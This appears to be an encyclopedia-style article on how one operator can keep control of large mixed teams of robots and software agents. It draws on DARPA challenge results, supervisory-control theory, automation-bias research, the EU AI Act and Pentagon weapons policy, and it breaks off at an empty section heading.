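# Human oversight of large mixed teams of robots and software agents: keeping an operator in control while the team keeps working

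## The operator, the team and the problem

Human oversight of robot teams is the problem of keeping a person in charge of many machines that work together, when there are too many to drive each one by hand. The machines may be ground robots, drones or software agents, which are programs that plan and act by themselves. A team that mixes these kinds, sometimes along with people, is called heterogeneous. The operator is the person responsible for what the team does while it works. Engineers have worked on the problem since about 2000, at first mostly for search and military robots, and it now also arises in robotaxi fleets and groups of software agents. The operator needs enough control to keep the team safe, but a team that keeps stopping to wait for the operator gets little done.

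### A report from underground

Both needs arise in a search for survivors. Suárez, Álvarez and Batschke (2026), in *Rescuers call for silence around earthquake rubble as window for survival narrows*, reported that aid agencies consider the first two to three days after an earthquake the best time to reach people alive. Victims in such disasters often far outnumber the medical responders, according to DARPA, the US defence research agency. If one person could direct robots to do the searching, the rest of the crew could dig and treat the injured.

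Researchers have often tested such teams in simulation, as *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search* (2022) points out, but the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge used real robots. They searched an unknown course of tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, phones and stand-ins for survivors. Each team of robots had one operator, whom the rules called the Human Supervisor, and nobody else could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. The rule was meant to keep human intervention low and push competitors towards robots that could map and navigate by themselves, according to the winners' own account, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

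*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the third-place entry, from the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE. The team used two wheeled Husky robots and two four-legged Spots, each with its own planning software.

Suppose one of the Spots finds a survivor. Its cameras detect the figure by the light of the robot's lamps, a laser scanner measures the distance, and a filter merges repeated sightings into one position. The robot then sends a report to the base station at the entrance through a chain of radio relays, some of which the Huskies dropped on the way in. If there is no radio link, the robot continues its mission. Once the report gets through, the operator's screen shows the type of object, its position, the robot's confidence and a picture. The operator can change the type or position before submitting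 the find to the contest's scoring computer. A find earned a point only if the type was right and the position was within five metres of the true one.

This report is a request, meaning a question, a problem or something to approve that a team member puts to the operator. The robot can explore the next passage while the operator studies the picture, so only the report is delayed. In a contest, that delay may lose the team a point. In a collapsed building, it would also keep a person under the rubble waiting for help.

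During the 60-minute prize run, the four robots worked by themselves except for five times when the operator took direct control of one. This is good evidence that one person can run a small mixed team for an hour with poor radio contact, but weak evidence about safety, because nobody's life depended on the result. A deployment in a real disaster used more people per robot. TRADR, a European research project on disaster-response robots, sent two ground robots and three drones to Amatrice, Italy, after the 2016 earthquake to make 3D models of two partly collapsed churches. In one church, the two ground robots alone took four people, because each robot had an operator and each operator had a helper.

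### Why a team is more than a collection

Four robots that each searched their own quarter of a cave would be a collection rather than a team. The operator could stop any one of them and lose only its quarter of the work.

MARBLE's robots depended on one another. The plan was to send in the Spots first, because they climb stairs and cover rough ground, and then the Huskies, each of which could carry six radio relays. A Spot deep in the course needed those relays to report what it found. If a Husky stops, the Spot may keep finding things, but the operator hears about them late or not at all. A halt in one place can therefore cause a delay elsewhere, and the operator may have trouble seeing the connection. The dependence was even tighter at Amatrice, where one ground robot filmed another so that the second robot's operator, who had no direct line of sight, could steer it through a very cramped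 space. If the first robot is halted, the second robot's operator loses that view.

Knowledge is also spread through the team. Each MARBLE robot built its own map and exchanged explored areas, finds and intended routes with the others when they came within radio range. The operator saw a robot's status and position only while the base station could reach it. A robot might therefore have met a blocked passage unknown to the operator, while the operator knew of a better entrance that the robot had never seen. Because neither the operator nor any robot has all the information, an order that looks sensible from the base station can be wrong for the robot's surroundings, and a robot can make a choice that suits its surroundings but is wrong for the search as a whole.

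A simulation in *PA-SaR* (2026) gives some idea of how much these ties matter. Four robots searched a map with ten victims and a fire, 100 times with a supervising layer that guided them and 100 times without. All four could explore, but only one could carry out rescues, and only its own detections led to rescue tasks. The supervised teams explored faster but rescued fewer people, 2.21 on average against 2.83. The supervision seems to have come from software rather than a person, so the result is not direct evidence about human operators. It does show that guidance can improve each robot's searching and still leave the team worse at its job when only one member can finish the task.

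### What the differences between members add

The operator of a heterogeneous team cannot learn one set of habits and apply it to every member, as they could if all the robots were the same model. Even in MARBLE's small fleet, the Huskies had four cameras, while the Spots had no rear camera because the added computer and power equipment blocked the view. Stair detection ran only on the Spots.

The differences are larger when some members fly. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) govern the Triage Challenge, a later contest in which drones and ground robots find and assess casualties at simulated disasters. Actors and manikins play the casualties. In the most demanding part, where the machines work alongside medics, a crew of up to six people could have ten machines active. Violante's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (2026) reports that the University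 of Maryland's RoboScout team won the final in November 2026 with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. The final simulated an open-air market after a tornado, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, cellars and cars and on the ground.

Under these rules a ground robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second and a drone at up to 15. At top speed, an operator watching both has about a third as long to notice a drone going the wrong way before it covers the same distance as a ground robot. A ground robot must stay at least 2 metres from any casualty. For drones, the minimum distance ranges from 1 metre for the lightest to 10 metres for those above 5 kilograms.

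They also stop differently, which matters more for oversight than speed does. When the crew triggers an emergency stop, a ground robot must cease all movement. A drone must hover or fly back to its launch point, and one not meant for indoor work may land where it is only if the operator directs it to. Drones usually fly home when they lose their radio link, but inside a building this is likely to end in a crash, so DARPA advises teams to have small indoor drones land in place instead. The rules forbid relaunching a drone that has landed this way during the run, so it can no longer take part in the search. A legged robot needs power to stay upright, so DARPA's own stop signal has to pause it without switching it off.

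In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. A wheeled robot on level ground is in a safe state when it stands still, but a drone in flight can hover only until its battery runs out. An operator who wants to "stop the team" is therefore asking different machines to do different things.

### Supervisory control and adjustable autonomy

The general term for the operator's position is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while machines carry out the details. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the work into five roles. The person plans before the automation starts, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome. The roles usually come in that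 order and may repeat within one task. Poor planning and instruction lead to more monitoring and intervention later.

How much the person must do during the run depends on who makes the final decision on each act. Chen and colleagues reproduce a well-known ten-level scale that runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it ignores the human. Levels 5 to 7 matter most here. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the act. At level 7, the computer acts first and then informs the person as necessary.

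People in the field often say that a human is "in the loop" when the operator must approve each act, and "on the loop" when the operator watches and may step in. If the operator is busy elsewhere, an act that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that the operator may only veto goes ahead. Requiring approval therefore prevents bad acts that nobody has looked at, and relying on a veto keeps good acts from being held up until someone reviews them.

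One team can use both. MARBLE's operator watched the robots' movements and stepped in occasionally, but checked their finds before submission. DARPA's Triage Challenge, by contrast, barred the crew from confirming or rejecting the casualty assessments that the software proposed. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* also describes a 15-point bonus, on top of a score out of 100, for machines that run autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario with medics. These rules reflect choices about what a contest should measure, so they don't settle what a rescue service should allow.

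The right to make a decision can also move between human and machine as the situation changes, a design called adjustable autonomy. A MARBLE robot normally chose its own route. The operator could send it to a particular spot, and the robot would still choose the path. With a joystick, the operator controlled the path too. Once the robot went out of radio range, it made every decision itself again, whether or not anyone had intended it to. Designers have to settle in advance who can start such a transfer and what happens when the other party is not there to receive it.

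### Four kinds of human input

*CERBERUS* (2022), an account of the winning team's earlier rounds in the Subterranean Challenge, says the operator could use the interface to check each robot's status, override its behaviour with a high-level command, request particular sensor data, and approve or discard reported finds. Status checks give the machines no input. The inputs that operators do send, in this system and others, fall into four kinds.

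- Orders set a goal or a limit, such as a place to search or an area to keep out of. A demand for extra sensor data is an order too.
- Answers reply to a request, as when the operator approves a find or discards it.
- Corrections change something already under way. MARBLE's five joystick interventions belong here.
- Stops bring one member, or all of them, to a safe state.

An answer is the only operator input that a machine prompts, by sending a request. The operator can choose when to give an order but not when a request arrives, and several may arrive at once. A team is therefore most likely to end up waiting for the operator when it needs an answer.

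A stop demands further attention from somebody, even though it looks like the simplest of the four. Under the Triage Challenge rules, a stopped ground robot stays put until an operator resumes manual control. If a safety officer triggered the stop, the Human Supervisor has to authorise the reset. This extra work comes when something has probably just gone wrong.

### The argument in outline

The case for the designs that later sections explain rests on a short argument.

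1. Safety requires that the operator keep overall control of the team.
2. The team cannot halt each time it needs input from the operator.
3. So the operator must exercise control while the team works.

Overall control means the operator's continuing ability to set the team's goals and limits, to learn in time what matters, and to change or stop what the team does. The usual reason for keeping an operator in control is that somebody has to answer for the team's actions and be able to prevent harm that the machines fail to recognise. The reason for keeping the team working is that delay also does damage. DARPA defines its most urgent class of casualty as someone with suspected life-threatening bleeding who needs intervention within five minutes, and a queue of unanswered requests can easily use up that time.

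The conclusion follows from the two premises only if overall control can take some form other than approving every act, through limits set beforehand, vetoes, or a stop that reliably works. If control meant approving every act, the premises would be a reason not to field such a team at all. The central question of the subject is whether limits, vetoes and stops amount to real control.

The argument applies only where the robots and agents outnumber the people who could attend to them, so one way around it is to add people. The crew at Amatrice did this, which was reasonable for two ground robots in a church. At the same ratio, a hundred robots would need two hundred people, who would then have to coordinate with one another.

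The second premise is also easy to overstate. It rules out halting for *every* input, but some halts do little harm. A Husky can stand in a tunnel for ten minutes without harming anyone, provided no other robot needs its relays. When DARPA's staff use their own emergency stop in the Triage Challenge, every ground robot stops, and the unaffected ones may restart once the danger has passed. The casualties are played by actors, so the delay does them no harm.

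People who built such systems had to deal with both demands at once. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes the interface for Team CoSTAR, another Subterranean Challenge entry. Among other things, the system was meant to avoid overwhelming the single operator while still meeting the mission's timing requirements.

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe set out the argument in full early on, in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004), when teams of the size they had in mind existed mainly in simulation. They wrote about large teams of robots, software agents and people overseen by a few humans. Earlier work on adjustable autonomy had mostly dealt with one machine and one person, where a slow answer delays only the machine waiting for it. In a team, it also delays every member whose own task depends on the decision. They proposed passing a decision to a person for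 a limited time, with a fallback ready if no answer came, so that the others could keep working.

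## What overall control is, and why safety is said to need it

Limits, vetoes and stops give an operator control only if the operator can use them. If a robot leaves radio range, for example, the operator can't stop it until it comes back. An inspector would have to check several things separately to find out whether an operator controls a team.

### Five conditions

Overall control requires all of the following.

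- Authority: the operator may change the team's goals, overrule any member and stop it, and the machines obey.
- Timely knowledge: whatever matters reaches the operator while there is still something to do about it.
- Working means to act: orders and stops get through to the machines and have the effect the operator expects.
- Enough time: the operator can notice a problem, think about it and act before the harm occurs.
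- A named person who answers for the result: everybody involved knows who that is before the work starts.

One condition can fail while the rest hold. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed two expert operators of search robots. One complained of having no way to know when a robot's motor had failed. The operator had the authority and the controls, but learned of the failure only on getting round to that robot and seeing that it hadn't moved.

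The condition about time can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to respond < time until the harm

DARPA's Triage Challenge allows drones to travel at up to 15 metres per second and ground robots at up to 5. If the left-hand side adds up to four seconds, a drone at top speed covers 60 metres in that time and a ground robot covers 20. If each has a wall 40 metres ahead, the operator can save the ground robot but not the drone. Capping the drone at 9 metres per second before launch would cut its distance to 36 metres and give the operator a chance to save it. Setting a limit in advance can therefore give the operator control during the flight that they would otherwise lack. The total time also grows with every machine added, since an operator looking at one robot won't notice trouble in another.

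The operator can also lose control temporarily, as happened whenever one of Team MARBLE's robots went out of radio range. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot could do in the meantime. It is less acceptable if the robot could meet a rescue worker in a narrow passage than if it could only get lost in an empty cave.

### Direct control, approval and responsibility

Under direct control, the operator determines a machine's movements. For some machines, no person could do this. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes Helix, a control system for humanoid robots that adjusts the joints on the order of a thousand times a second. A humanoid also has to keep its balance when its network connection drops, so balancing has to be controlled on the robot itself. An operator can still make the kind of decisions that overall control is about, such as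 where the robot goes and whether it may work near people.

Direct control of one robot can reduce overall control of the team. An operator in the study by Robinson and colleagues said that picking up the joystick left no room for anything else. If two robots needed driving at once, the operator had to choose between them.

An operator who approves every act can still lack overall control, because acts that look fine one at a time can add up to something the operator would not have chosen. Suppose four robots each make a reasonable request to explore a passage deeper in a cave. If the operator approves all four, no robot stays near enough to the entrance to relay messages, and the operator loses contact with the whole team. To prevent this, the operator needs to be able to see the plan and change it, which answering yes-or-no questions doesn't allow.

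A person can be legally responsible without having any control. A company director, for example, may be liable for an overnight accident in a warehouse. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) expected the supervisors of robot teams on offshore energy platforms to be accountable for the outcome while working far from the scene of fast-moving events. Making those supervisors accountable protects nobody on the platform if they lack knowledge or time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Naming a responsible person is still useful, because that person then has a reason to demand better instruments, but it meets only the last of the five conditions.

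Campaigners and diplomats who debate autonomous weapons use a related term, "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed defining it by two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A system might meet both conditions with nobody watching, if it were designed well enough. Overall control is stricter on this point because it requires an operator who can step in during the run.

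### Two hard cases

An operator who can stop the whole team at any moment but sees nothing of what it is doing has authority and a working control, but no basis for deciding when to use it. They can only stop the team at random or never stop it. Stopping the team without knowing what it is doing may also cause damage, for instance by grounding a drone inside a building where nobody can fetch it.

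An emergency stop button becomes useful once someone other than the operator can see the robot. In the missions that Robinson and colleagues ran, a safety observer followed each robot on foot and could trigger its emergency stop, while the operator sat in a separate building. One operator said this let them leave that worry to the observers. The person who sees trouble can therefore be different from the person who controls the robot, provided that whoever sees it can act or can reach someone who can in time. The arrangement fails when the trouble is between robots, as with the lost radio link above, because each observer sees only one robot.

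A different operator sees every request and approves each one within two seconds. Although this person formally has final authority over everything the team does, whether they control anything depends on what a person can judge in that time. Two seconds may be long enough to recognise a backpack in a clear photograph, but it isn't long enough to work out whether a building is empty.

People in a hurry also use less of the information available to them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, without using all the cues they had. Critics raised a related concern about military targeting at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, warning that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

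An operator who never refuses a request may be supervising an excellent team or may have stopped reading, and the approval record alone can't show which. One way to find out would be to insert known errors into the requests and count how many the operator catches. If the operator approves a planted error as quickly as everything else, the approval step adds a two-second delay without improving safety.

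### Four arguments for overall control

People who say that safety needs an operator in overall control may have any of four arguments in mind, and these don't all support the same amount of control.

The most obvious reason for overall control is to prevent physical harm. Robots are heavy and sometimes go where they shouldn't. During the Australian missions, one robot pulled on temporary fencing, another fell into a ditch and another caught on a piece of equipment. When people are nearby, somebody has to be able to stop a robot that does this.

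The argument from harm holds for slow or unforeseen dangers. For a collision half a second away, an automatic brake is the better protection because it reacts faster than an operator, who can do little in that time. Operators also cause accidents. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures, and one of their own operators recalled a cave run in which the crew lost confidence in the robots, took over by hand and rolled them, damaging the hardware. But an automatic brake works only against hazards that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect. In one mission without operator control, the operator watched a Spot robot walk into a patch of grass and fall. The operator would have steered it away and thought that doing so might have prevented the fall.

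Another argument holds that people should make some decisions on moral or political grounds, such as which casualty gets the only stretcher or whether to use force, even if machines would make them more accurately. The people affected can question a human decision-maker, vote them out or take them to court.

A serious objection is that if software sorted casualties better than a tired medic, more people would die if we insisted on the medic. People can also settle such questions beforehand, in a triage protocol or a rule of engagement, and leave the machine to apply it. A defender of human control can accept this, since the protocol is itself a human decision, but would still want someone to be able to suspend it in cases its writers did not foresee. This argument supports human authority over priorities and exceptions much more strongly than it supports having a person approve each application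 of the rule. That authority could belong to a hospital or a parliament as well as to the operator.

Operators also have knowledge the team lacks. In the Australian missions, they used one robot's findings to judge which kind of robot suited the next stretch, and they noticed when a whole branch of the course was still unexplored. Outdoors, robots sometimes stalled because they treated a wide open space as a huge unexplored area, when a person could see at a glance that it was empty.

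The robots, though, have information that the operator lacks, and an operator's confident guess can be wrong. After one mission, an operator admitted expecting the robots' choice of paths to leave them short of time, but they covered the ground quickly. Operators should therefore be able to add information without taking over. In these missions, they could mark a region as a priority and leave the robots to divide up the work. The robots operated under this kind of directed autonomy for about 70% of the time in missions with operator control. However, the safety argument based on what the operator notices weakens as robots get better at detecting the same things, whereas the moral argument does not depend on who performs better.

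The last argument is that robots running the same software can share faults. Ten of them searching a building may well make the same mistake at the same moment, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Nguyen and colleagues warn that unsafe knowledge can spread through a connected fleet. In their factory example, the robots get new skills in a nightly update, so a bad skill learned on Monday could be in every machine on Tuesday. Each robot's own checks may then miss the problem, because the checks share the flaw. An operator who can halt all the robots at once provides protection that doesn't depend on those checks.

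A heterogeneous team is less exposed to this, since a skill learned by one body doesn't transfer easily to another. But different bodies often share a map, a radio network or a set of coordinates. They also share an operator, and a mistaken order to the whole team can spread an error as surely as a software bug. Each of the Australian missions began with the operator locating the starting gate, which fixed the coordinates for every later find. An error of six metres there would have put every robot's reports outside the five-metre tolerance. To catch a fault like that, the operator needs some source of information besides the team's own reports, because the shared map contains the same error.

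### What an operator added in 16 missions

These arguments assume that human control improves results, and researchers can measure whether it does. Robinson and colleagues tried to measure this with robots from Team CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team that tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge final and came second on a tie-break.

The researchers began with logs from four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the team had staged itself after the official cave event was cancelled because of the pandemic. The operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours. The team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects, including two that no robot had detected and that the operator found by reading the map. Because the operator had steered so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots could manage alone.

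They then ran twelve missions of 30 minutes each over three days at a test site in Brisbane. The course changed daily, with temporary fences, barrels and dead ends, and always held 16 objects. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, and two missions had a second Spot. Each of the two operators ran each day's course twice. In the first mission they could steer the robots, set waypoints and change the search area. In the next, they sent the robots to a starting point and after that could only confirm or reject the finds.

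The missions without control still had operators, because the object detectors produced so many false alarms that somebody had to check them. These operators could not correct a wrong label or position, even when the picture showed the mistake. The logs list these results for each pair of missions.

| Pair of missions | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
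| Course 1, second pair | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16, and 2 more after time ran out |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report that the robots found 90 of 96 objects with control and 81 without. The 81 seems to include the two late finds. Either way, most of the gap comes from a single pair of missions, in which the robots found 7 objects alone and 14 with an operator. An added obstacle had left a narrow gap on that course, and the robots working alone failed to explore much of the area beyond it. The operator thought that a short push with the joystick or a couple of waypoints would have got them going again. Without that pair, the totals are 76 with control and 72 without, or 74 without if the late finds are counted.

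So the operator added little on most days and a great deal on one. This suggests that an average over many easy missions would understate the operator's value, and a trial on a course full of narrow gaps would exaggerate it.

With operator control, the robots covered about 17,700 square metres, compared with 15,900 without it, and made their first find after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But the operators handled reports more slowly. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without control, and then another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Both operators also rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they had control.

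The extra work of steering probably explains part of the delays, but the order of the missions may also have contributed. The mission with control always came first, so by the second mission the operator had already seen the same objects on the same course and may have recognised them faster. Because the order never changed, the two causes can't be separated.

The experiment had too few safety-related stops to support much of a conclusion about safety. There were two in the missions with control and three in those without. Robinson and colleagues convert these into one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with control and one per 371 without, but a single extra fall would have erased the difference. Observers with stop buttons walked beside the robots in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence that letting an expert steer can rescue a stuck team, but it doesn't show whether the team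 would be safe if nobody could stop it. Both operators had done about 100 earlier runs, so a novice might well have helped less or done harm.

### Over-reliance, lost awareness and wandering attention

An operator can formally meet all five conditions and still fail to use them. Psychologists call one form of this failure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people ran a simulated system while handling several tasks at once. An automated aid diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. It helped overall, both with finding faults and with answering messages as a side task, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis when it gave one.

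In the same experiment, participants who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to go back to working by hand. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. That recommendation is hard to apply to large teams, which need a lot of automation because nobody can work a hundred machines by hand. The participants were finding faults rather than controlling robots, and their aid was far simpler than today's systems. A better aid makes fewer errors, but its users may also get less practice at catching them.

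Trust may depend on a person's first experience as much as on the machine's past performance. Hastie and colleagues asked 25 people recruited on a university campus to resolve an emergency on a simulated oil rig within three minutes. A talking robot acted as go-between for the participant and the robot team. Each person did this twice, once choosing which robots to send and where, and once agreeing to actions the go-between proposed. A human experimenter partly controlled the go-between behind the scenes.

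Overall, the amount of control made no significant difference to trust. However, participants who began by agreeing to proposals expected the go-between to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began by choosing. This was one item on a 14-item questionnaire in a small study, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters for the two-second approver, because saying yes a few times would make a newcomer less suspicious.

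After watching the robots work alone, the expert operators in Australia also became more trusting and said they would intervene less in future. The results justified much of that trust. But one operator pointed out that a Spot would almost certainly have fallen badly in a rough area nicknamed the playground, and that it was lucky the software had not sent it there. An operator who has seen several good runs may become less alert to dangers that the robots happened not to meet.

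When automation does everything, the operator has to stay alert for a rare event, which Chen and colleagues warn leads to complacency and mistakes. Even an operator who isn't bored may not direct the attention freed by automation to the right task. One of the Australian operators, who had no steering to do at the time, submitted several finds only near the end of a mission after being distracted by the robots "doing cool things".

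More involvement keeps the operator informed, but it tires them, as the workload ratings show, and can lead them to intervene needlessly. One operator admitted to intervening more on a day that had begun with robot trouble and a bad mood. The problem persists with newer machines. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still listed accountable human oversight among the open problems for connected humanoids.

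### What the rules demand

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general law on the subject, in Article 14. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are those used in certain listed areas, such as biometrics, and those that are part of certain regulated products or are such products themselves. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things:

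- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities cover knowledge, authority and means fairly well. The term "safe state" in the stop provision matters for a mixed team because its members stop in different ways. The requirement about bias is weaker, because a person can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong diagnosis, and the article does not require a test of whether overseers catch errors.

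Article 14 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee and no minimum time for that person to react. It generally doesn't require a person to approve each act. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

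None of this binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a model is already on the market before the relevant date, its maker can go on selling new units without meeting the rules as long as the design stays the same.

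The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Meanwhile, companies that want to prepare can consult a guideline on human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

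The same regulation also exempts AI-enabled machinery, which probably includes many ground robots, from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, including Article 14. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Drones come under aviation law, where the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules. A mixed team could therefore fall under several sets of rules, even though one operator has to oversee it as a whole.

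The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The US Department of Defense has a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

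That definition shows how much the policy permits. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot, and a commander may exercise the human judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. A weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. A search team might use the same combination of a limit set beforehand and a request to the operator when the limit is reached.

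The directive's terms are now disputed. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the definitions. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that Congress had also taken up the subject. Both chambers would still have to pass such rules before they could bind the Pentagon.

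## Why the team cannot stop for every human input

The AI Act's stop button lets a person halt a machine. A machine may also halt because it can't continue without an answer from the operator. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of the team stops, how long the operator takes to answer, and what happens around the stopped machines in the meantime.

### Three kinds of halt

In a team halt, every member stops until the operator has answered. In a member halt, only the member that sent the request stops. In a task halt, that member sets aside the task it asked about and does something else, as Team MARBLE's robots did after reporting a find.

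A team halt makes sense when the question affects the whole team. If the operator suspects that the shared map is off by six metres, every robot that keeps working may add more wrong positions to it. A task halt is possible only if the robot has other work to do. A search robot can usually try another passage, but a robotaxi with a passenger at a junction has only one task, so suspending it stops the car.

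### What a halt costs

While a machine waits, its surroundings change. If an operator confirms from a two-minute-old picture that a junction is clear, the car still has to check for itself before moving. After the whole team stops, every member's information is out of date.

Some machines, such as drones, can't wait for long, and even a stationary electric car uses power. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco trapped dozens of robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026), and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The cars were stuck in traffic rather than waiting for a human answer, but a long enough wait for one would also have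 drained their batteries.

When one member halts, it also holds up any member that depends on it, and two halted members can each keep the other from resuming. Suppose a robot in a doorway waits for permission to go on, and the operator needs a picture from the robot behind it before deciding. The second robot can't get past to take the picture, so neither moves until the operator finds another way.

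The doorway example also shows that a stopped machine takes up space. On a road, it can block an ambulance or cause a collision.

A task halt avoids most of these problems because the machine keeps moving. The delay instead harms whoever needs the task done, such as the survivor whose position is in an unread report. It is also easier to overlook, since a team with fifty suspended tasks may look as busy as a team with none.

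### A hundred members and one operator

A team can lose work when its members have to wait for the operator. Suppose a team has 100 members, each member needs an answer after every 20 minutes of work, and the operator takes 30 seconds per answer. With everyone working, 100 / 20 = 5 requests arrive per minute, but the operator can answer only 2.

If the whole team stops for each request, it works for 0.2 minutes before the next request arrives and then waits for 0.5 minutes. It therefore works about 29% of the time (0.2 / 0.7).

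If only the member that sent the request waits, the operator's speed limits how many members can work at once. The operator answers two requests a minute, and each answer lets one member work for 20 minutes, so about 2 × 20 = 40 of the 100 members are working at any moment and the other 60 are waiting. Each member gets an answer every 100 / 2 = 50 minutes. It works for 20 of those minutes, queues for 29.5, and waits another half minute while the operator deals with its request.

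If no member waits for an answer, all 100 keep working, but the operator still answers only 2 of the 5 requests that arrive each minute. The members settle the other 3 with their own fallback decisions, which adds up to 180 of the 300 requests each hour.

| Rule | Members working on average | Requests per minute | Settled by the operator | Settled by fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole team halts | 29 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
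| Only the member with the request halts | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody halts | 100 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The first two results are close because each answer allows the same amount of work under both rules, either 20 minutes from one member or 12 seconds from all 100. Halting the whole team does worse only because the operator has nothing to answer during those 12 seconds.

Whether a request halts the whole team or only one member matters more in a smaller team. With 20 members, one request arrives for each minute that everyone is working, and each halt lasts half a minute. If the whole team halts, it works for 1 minute in every 1.5, or 67% of the time. If only the member with the request halts, that member loses half a minute in every 20.5, so the team works at about 98% of its capacity.

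These figures assume that the members are identical and independent, that their requests are evenly spaced, and that the operator never tires, makes a mistake or needs time to switch between problems. They also assume that halting a member does no harm beyond the lost work. The last row of the table further assumes that a fallback is always available and lets the member work for another 20 minutes. A real operator's limit, which researchers call fan-out, would probably be lower than 40 members.

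The least realistic assumption is that requests arrive evenly spaced, because one event can cause many requests. The operator of the 20-member team is free about half the time. If 20 requests arrive one by one, the team loses 10 minutes of members' work in total. If smoke drifts across the site and all 20 members send a request at once, the first waits 30 seconds, the last waits 10 minutes, and the total loss is 105 minutes.

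Fallbacks would keep this team moving, but if no member waited longer than a minute, the operator would answer only two requests and the machines would settle the other 18 themselves. A person normally makes all of this team's decisions, but software would then make nine-tenths of them, just when something unusual had happened.

Extra operators help more with a steady load than with a burst. Three people could answer 6 requests per minute, enough to keep about 98 of the team's 100 members working. But if all 100 sent a request at once, the last member would still wait about 17 minutes for an answer. If the requests all concerned the same problem, an operator could settle them in 30 seconds, provided the software allowed one answer to go to everyone.

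### The San Francisco power cut

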